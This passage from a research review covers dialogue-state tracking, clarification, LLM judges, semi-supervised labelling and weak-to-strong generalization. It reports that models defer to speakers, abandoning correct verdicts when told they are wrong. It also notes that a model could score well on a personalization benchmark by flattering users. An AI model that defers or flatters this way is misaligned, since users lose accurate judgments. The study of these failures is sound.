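Their model takes the conversation as input and generates the dialogue state, as other LLM-based trackers do. The team added a small classifier, the "accountability head", that uses the same conversation to estimate how likely each possible slot is to belong in the state. This matters most for omissions, because an LLM can attach a confidence score to a slot it generated but not to one it left out.

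Training combines two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{slots}}$$

The first term grows when the model writes the wrong state, and the second when the classifier gives the wrong slot probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts, and 0.25 worked best on MultiWOZ. Let $B$ be the set of slots in the written state and $p_s$ the classifier's probability for slot $s$. The system then corrects the state with two thresholds:

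$$\text{remove } s \in B \ \text{ if } \ p_s < 0.1, \qquad \text{add } s \notin B \ \text{ if } \ p_s \geq 0.5$$

Suppose a user asks for a park in the centre of town, and the model writes only *attraction type: park*. The classifier gives the missing slot, *attraction area*, a probability of 0.81, which is above 0.5, so the system flags it. The system can correct itself by giving the model the slot's name to fill in with "centre", or ask the user whether they want somewhere central. Without either step, it might recommend a park on the outskirts, and a user who trusts it might go there.

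Dey and colleagues measured joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns in which the predicted state exactly matches the correct one. This measure is strict, since a state with four correct slots and one missing counts as wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached a joint goal accuracy of 64.34% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the classifier raised this to 67.13% before any correction, presumably because learning which slots matter also helps the model write them. Self-correction then raised it to 70.51%. Together, the two steps reduced the share of turns with a missing slot from 23.7% to 14.4%.

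The team calls 70.51% state of the art, but the comparison excludes models trained on additional synthetic data, which reach about 80%. The finding that a lightweight addition can locate errors is more useful.

Self-correction can also introduce errors into a correct state. In one conversation, the user wants a Tuesday train after 15:15, and the system offers one from Cambridge that leaves too early. The user complains about the time but never mentions a departure station. The model's state is correct, but the classifier gives *departure: Cambridge* a probability of 0.75, and the system adds it, though asking the user first could have prevented the error.

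### Does friction reduce over-reliance?

Both teams present friction as a remedy for over-reliance, but neither tested it on real users. İnan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini simulate the user. Dey and colleagues had the same model answer "Agree" or "Disagree" when the system asked about a suspicious slot. Accuracy reached 70.78%, about the same as with self-correction.

The researchers told the simulated user to be cooperative, and they argue that a real cooperative person would probably do better. But someone who trusts the system too much isn't cooperative in this sense and may answer "Agree" to everything, which is the behaviour friction is supposed to change.

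If the user always agrees, the system adds every slot it predicts is missing and never removes one it predicts is wrong. Dey and colleagues tested that combination of thresholds for another purpose, and it reached 69.31% joint goal accuracy. This suggests that a user who checks carefully and one who approves everything would score less than two points apart, which makes joint goal accuracy almost useless as a measure of trust.

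Task success has a similar problem, as with ReSpAct, because it can rise without the user becoming more alert. A direct test would give people both right and wrong suggestions, with and without friction, and count how often they accepted each kind. Both counts matter because friction could also make people reject good advice. As evidence that interruptions can reduce over-reliance, İnan and colleagues cite earlier work on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice.

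### The cost of asking

One objection to asking users questions is that it wastes time. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which Hakkani-Tür co-wrote with nine others, tested this objection on MultiWOZ. It used a design common in industry, where a supervisor model passes each request to a specialist for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis or attractions.

The difficulty in such a system is deciding which agent should question the user. In the team's example, a user wants a restaurant table for Friday at 8pm. The supervisor asks how many people are coming, because any booking needs that number. It leaves the choice of food to the restaurant specialist, which has access to the database and offers three Italian restaurants with a table free. Only one of the two agents may ask a question in any turn.

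| Who may ask | Success, best of five runs | Success, average | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 53.7% | 6.53 |
| Specialists | 55.6% | 54.9% | 5.53 |
| Supervisor | 57.1% | 55.5% | 5.11 |
| Both | 62.3% | 58.4% | 4.86 |

The gain from 54.5% to 62.3% compares the best run of each version. The average gain is smaller, at 4.7 points, but still much larger than the variation between runs. The shorter conversations are direct evidence against the objection. An agent that gets the missing details at the start doesn't have to offer the wrong restaurant, hear why it is wrong and search again.

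Which questions the agents ask also matters. When the team removed the supervisor's instructions for handling vague requests, average success fell to 52.2%, slightly below the rate for the version that asked no questions.

GPT-4o played the user, however, and a simulated user doesn't get bored or give up. In about 1% of conversations, the agent kept asking the same question and the simulator kept giving the same answer, which few people would put up with. Turn counts also don't measure the effort each answer takes. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure user satisfaction.

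### Judging a claim and judging a speaker

An LLM also judged whether each MAC conversation had succeeded. Researchers now use LLMs as judges throughout this field, and people ask chatbots to settle their arguments. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tested whether a model's verdict on a fact stays the same when a person states that fact.

The study uses 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The model judges each answer twice, once as a bare statement (the factual version) and once as something Speaker 2 says in a short dialogue (the conversational version). GPT-4o rejected the bare statement that sugar may make children hyper, citing a lack of scientific support. When Speaker 2 made the same claim, GPT-4o accepted it, citing common belief and anecdotes.

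The team then measured the change in accuracy for five small models:

| Model | Accepting right answers: factual → conversational | Rejecting wrong answers: factual → conversational |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 80.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 90.4% → 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 75.9% → 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 79.7% → 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 83.5% → 85.5% |

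The average change was 9.24 percentage points, but this counts rises and falls alike, so it is not an average loss. GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy, for example, rose from 70.2% to 71.2%. Three of the models agreed with the speaker more often, whether the speaker was right or wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B became a little more critical. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues later named such shifts "dialogic deference" and created the score that Hakkani-Tür presented in her 2026 keynote.

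Deference may not explain all of the change. In the factual version, the model judges whether something is *the* correct answer, which is a stricter standard than whether a speaker is correct. A model might reject a true but oddly worded answer under the first standard but accept it under the second. The very low scores for accepting right answers in the factual version fit this explanation. A fairer comparison would use the same wording and change only whether a person makes the claim.

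The team also challenged every correct verdict by telling the model "The previous answer is incorrect" and asking it to reconsider, without giving a reason. The share of wrong speakers that GPT-4o mini correctly rejected fell from 67.3% to 24.8%. Gemma held up better, with the share of right speakers it accepted falling from 84.4% to 55.8%. The test is somewhat unfair because the model has only two options, so if it believes the challenge, it has to switch to the wrong answer.

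Even so, the result exposes a weakness in positive friction. When the system asks a clarifying question, the user may respond with a mistaken correction, and a model that yields this easily will accept it as readily as a correct one.

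## Learning from weaker models and imperfect data

A mistaken label in the training data can affect every later conversation, while a user's mistaken correction affects just one. Careful human labels are expensive, so developers often have a model produce some of the labels and accept that a few will be wrong. Hakkani-Tür has worked on this trade-off since the early 2000s, first using a call classifier at AT&T to produce labels and, in her recent papers, an LLM.

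### Sorting calls at AT&T

AT&T's "How May I Help You?" system answered customer-care calls and sorted each request into one or more of 49 types, such as "Account Balance Request". This was the simplest kind of spoken language understanding, but the classifier still needed thousands of hand-labelled requests.

In a patent application, Hakkani-Tur, Schapire and Tur (2005), in *Combining active and semi-supervised learning for spoken language understanding*, divided that work between people and the classifier. People label a small first batch, and the classifier trains on it. For each remaining request $s$, the classifier estimates the probability of every call type $c_j$ and takes the highest as its confidence:

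$$CS(s) = \max_j P(c_j \mid s)$$

In the active-learning half, people label the requests that score below a chosen threshold. The system keeps the classifier's own labels for the rest, a form of semi-supervised learning, and then retrains the classifier on both sets. For example, "I would like to know my account balance" might score 0.95 and need no human label, while a rambling complaint about an unfamiliar charge might score 0.3 and go to a person.

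A 2005 journal article with the same title noted that using either method alone unbalances the data. If people label only the doubtful requests, the data contains too many rare and difficult ones. Adding the requests that the classifier labeled with confidence brings back the ordinary ones.

Tur and Hakkani-Tür had already tested machine labelling on its own in *Exploiting Unlabeled Utterances for Spoken Language Understanding* (2003). A classifier trained on 5,000 human-labelled requests, plus others it had labelled itself, performed as well as one trained on 8,000 human-labelled requests. They found that the method usually reduced the human labelling needed by about 30%. The gain was consistent only when people had labelled fewer than 15,000 requests, because a classifier with many human labels learns little from its own.

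The threshold removes doubtful errors but not confident ones. If the classifier is sure that requests to cancel a plan are questions about calling plans, it trains on that mistake and no person ever sees it. (The accountability head that Dey and colleagues built two decades later also relies on probability thresholds.)

### Weak-to-strong generalization

At AT&T, people could check any label if they had time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) is about future models whose work people could not check, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such model existed yet, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

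They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the strong student outperforms its weak teacher, that is weak-to-strong generalization. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct answers, which gave a "ceiling", and calculated how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

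$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the result is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found roughly this value on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised it to nearly 0.8. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their chatbots.

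A student model can outperform its teacher if it already has most of the relevant knowledge from its original training and the teacher's labels only need to bring it out. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved that this can happen in two-layer networks. Their strong model starts with a rough estimate of which features matter for a task, and the weak model's outputs are enough to make that estimate exact. The strong model also keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase skills that resemble the new task. The proof assumes the initial rough estimate, and two-layer networks are far simpler than LLMs.

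The OpenAI experiments may also make the problem look easier than it will be. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman model will have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model may be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model.

### A small model that steers a large one

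Three of Hakkani-Tür's recent papers also pair models of different strengths, but none trains a strong model on a weak model's labels. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024), with Hakkani-Tür as last author, looks most like that approach. It uses a small model to make a large one write in a particular person's style.

Suppose a manager wants to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. A large model drafts the email from bullet points, with no information about how the manager writes. It then compares its draft with the email the manager actually sent and writes rules that would make the draft match, perhaps "skip the greeting and use two short sentences". A small model, Llama 3 8B, trains on many such cases until it can produce suitable rules from the bullet points alone. For each new email, the small model writes the rules and the large model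 follows them. This avoids retraining the large model, which most users couldn't do.

The team tested this on Enron emails, *New Yorker* articles and Amazon reviews, asking judges which text was closest to the original. The figures show how often they chose the rule-guided text:

| Compared with | GPT-4o as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no rules | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Large model, shown a few samples | 62.0% | 73.4% |
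| Small model fine-tuned on the person's texts | 83.9% | 92.2% |
| Rules written without a draft to compare | 63.4% | 52.0% |

The fine-tuned small model did badly with people partly because it often invented important facts. In the last row, human judges barely preferred the result of comparing a draft with the original, which casts doubt on that step.

Only the small model learns in training, and the rules it learns come from the large model. This is the reverse of weak-to-strong generalization. The large model has to read the person's emails to write the rules, which limits the privacy benefit of running the small model on one's own computer.

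### Learning preferences during a conversation

In *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, Wu, Fung and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer users' preferences during a conversation, because few users have an organized archive of their writing. Hakkani-Tür is the fifth of the six authors.

GPT-4o generated 71 personalities and 330 profiles covering things like jobs and hobbies. A filter discarded any that were too similar. Random combinations of the two gave 3,310 personas. GPT-4o then played each persona as the user in a chat of up to ten turns, revealing a little at a time. At every turn, another copy of GPT-4o listed what the user had revealed so far, a third wrote a reply using that list, and a fourth wrote one without it. The models in training first learned to imitate the tailored replies and then to favour them over the untailored ones.

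The team's benchmark, ALOE, has 100 further personas that human annotators checked. GPT-4o plays the user again and rates how well each reply suits the persona, from 1 to 5.

| Model | First turn: before → after training | Tenth turn: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 2.87 → 4.05 | 4.70 → 4.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.38 → 4.06 | 3.46 → 4.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 → 3.85 | 3.68 → 4.60 |
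| OLMo 7B | 2.55 → 4.23 | 2.82 → 4.88 |

The team reports an average improvement of 32%, but much of it appears on the first turn, when the model has seen only one message and has had little chance to learn about the user. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on the *untailored* replies also raised its average score, from 3.81 to 4.16. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from GPT-4o's conversational style, which a GPT-4o judge might well favour, although human raters largely agreed with its scores. Mistral's gain doubled between the first turn and the tenth, which is the best evidence that the method works as intended.

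ALOE now has little room to separate good models. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025), Qwen3-8B reached 4.70 by the tenth turn with no special method and 4.99 with one. *LikeBench* (2025) criticises the benchmark for covering only one session per user, describing personalities in keywords such as "extroverted", and reducing everything to one alignment score. The judge's instructions also cover style, relevance and how human a reply sounds, but not whether it is true. This is a more serious gap, given how readily models defer to a speaker, because a model could score well by flattering the user.

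This is not weak-to-strong generalization either. GPT-4o wrote the training data, and the students were much smaller models.

### Aiming past the model that writes the data

If an LLM writes the training data, its ability may limit what a student model can learn. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a "quality ceiling" in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* and try to get past it with a small set of excellent examples. Hakkani-Tür is again the last author.

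An earlier version, Mehri, Chen and colleagues' *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), describes a procedure that starts from LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and responses. GPT-4o mini writes notes on what makes each instruction and response good. It uses the notes on each instruction to write new instructions on similar subjects or needing similar skills. It then drafts a response to each new instruction and improves the draft using the notes on the original response. The usual method has a model criticise every new draft separately, so 10,000 examples need 10,000 critiques instead of notes on 1,000 originals.

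The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 10,000 examples and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 22.90% to 43.96%. Fine-tuning on the original LIMA examples alone gave 32.45%.

Critiquing each draft separately scored 42.92%, so the new method's advantage on this test is small enough to be noise. The advantage was clearer on Arena-Hard, a similar test, where the new method scored 35.9% against 30.8%. The 8B model beat Llama 3.1 405B on AlpacaEval, 43.96% to 39.26%, but on Arena-Hard the larger model won 69.3% of its comparisons, nearly twice the 8B model's share.

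It is less clear whether the student outperformed its generator, GPT-4o mini, because the main comparisons in the 2025 version show a large improvement but leave that model out. Even if it did, the result would differ from what Burns and colleagues studied, because the extra quality is supposed to come from good reference examples, whereas a weak-to-strong student has to improve on its teacher using what it already knows.

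### Alice

*Alice* (2025) is about weak-to-strong generalization proper, but Hakkani-Tür is not one of its authors. The version of April 11, 2025 lists Shujin Wu, Cheng Qian, Yi R. Fung, Paul Pu Liang and Heng Ji. The paper could easily be mistaken for her work because Wu, Qian, Fung and Ji wrote the paper on individual preferences with her, and *Alice* cites it.

In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student copies the teacher's answers, while Alice lets the student correct them first. In the paper's example, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The weak teacher miscalculates half of 48 as 20 and answers 68, which an ordinary student would then train on.

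In Alice, the teacher answers every question 100 times and includes its reasoning. A program clusters similar answers, and one from the largest cluster becomes the teacher's official answer. A Qwen model with 70 billion parameters then compares one answer from each cluster and writes a short first-person statement of what the teacher is unsure about. Here, the statement is that the teacher is "quite uncertain" about half of 48.

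The student has also answered the question by itself. It receives its own answer, the teacher's answer and the statement of uncertainty, and it can keep its answer, adopt the teacher's or write a new one. Here it writes that half of 48 is 24 and the total is 72. The researchers fine-tune the student on these revised answers. The teacher was trained on correct answers to a different half of the questions, but the student never sees an answer key.

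When the student is much larger than the teacher, Alice adds a middle step, called a cascade. A model with 1.5 billion parameters teaches one with 3 billion, which then teaches one with 7 billion.

If a teacher makes the same mistake 100 times, its answers don't disagree, so the statement of uncertainty won't cover the mistake. The AT&T work had the same problem with confident errors, but Alice has a second safeguard in the student's own answer. In a question about a weightlifter, the teacher added 135 and 265 and got 300 instead of 400. The statement of uncertainty covered only a later step, but the student still corrected the sum.

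### How good are Alice's results?

These are accuracy scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The baseline is ordinary weak-to-strong training on the teacher's answers and reasoning.

| Teacher → student | Baseline | Alice | Student trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 57.7% | 72.3% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 7B (cascade) | 64.4% | 79.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 1B → 3B | 40.0% | 68.9% | 54.0% |
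| Llama 1B → 8B (cascade) | 45.6% | 77.9% | 64.2% |

Wu, Qian and colleagues report "relative gains" over the baseline of 4.0% for knowledge, 22.62% for maths and 12.11% for logic, but these are average differences in percentage points. On the knowledge questions, Alice gained an average of 7.4 points on TriviaQA but only 0.6 on HotpotQA, where the Llama 3B student fell from 25.56% to 22.09%.

The cascade comparisons also overstate Alice's advantage, because the baseline apparently had no middle-sized model. In a separate experiment with Qwen, the team gave the baseline one too, and its GSM8K score rose from 64.4% to 67.5%. Alice's lead is still good, but it shrinks from 14.8 points to 11.6 on GSM8K and from 12.8 to 6.7 on the logic questions.

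The most surprising claim is that Alice beats training on correct answers in all 16 comparisons. For the Llama cascade on GSM8K, the baseline recovers 47% of the gap between teacher and "ceiling", much like the early OpenAI result, while Alice recovers 139%. A figure above 100% means that the ceiling was not the limit of what the student could do. Outside maths, the students in that comparison had trained on answers without reasoning. The scoring there also accepts any response that contains the right answer, which favours longer responses.

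On GSM8K the comparison students did get worked solutions, so those explanations don't apply. But all the student models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and training on someone else's short solutions may have made them worse at maths. The main results don't include the students' scores before any of this training. If the Qwen 3B student could already solve 75% of the problems, Alice's 72.3% would be a loss. Without those scores, it is impossible to tell how much of Alice's advantage comes from teaching the student and how much from avoiding damage to it.

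The team also did not try having the student revise its own work without a teacher. The teacher clearly has some influence, since the Qwen 7B student's GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 70.7% (without the cascade) when a Llama 1B model that was much worse at maths replaced the Qwen 1.5B teacher. But this could mean that a good teacher helps or only that a bad one does harm.

The 70B model is another difficulty because it is far larger than any of the students. It is instructed to stick to the teacher's knowledge, and it can spot a disagreement without having the right answer, but its statements could still hint at where the mistake is. Removing them lowered the Qwen 7B student's score from 79.2% to 72.7%, so more than half of the gain over the published baseline remains. This research is meant to prepare for a situation in which the student is the strongest model available, so there would be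 no larger model to write the statements.

Wu, Qian and colleagues mention a different limit, that teacher and student exchange answers only once. They tried two rounds, without promising results. *Allspark* (2026) takes the idea further by having a weak teacher and a student take turns writing parts of the same chain of reasoning. It also trains the teacher instead of the student, whose parameters stay fixed. The teacher is rewarded when the student's final answer is correct, so it learns to write whatever helps the student most.
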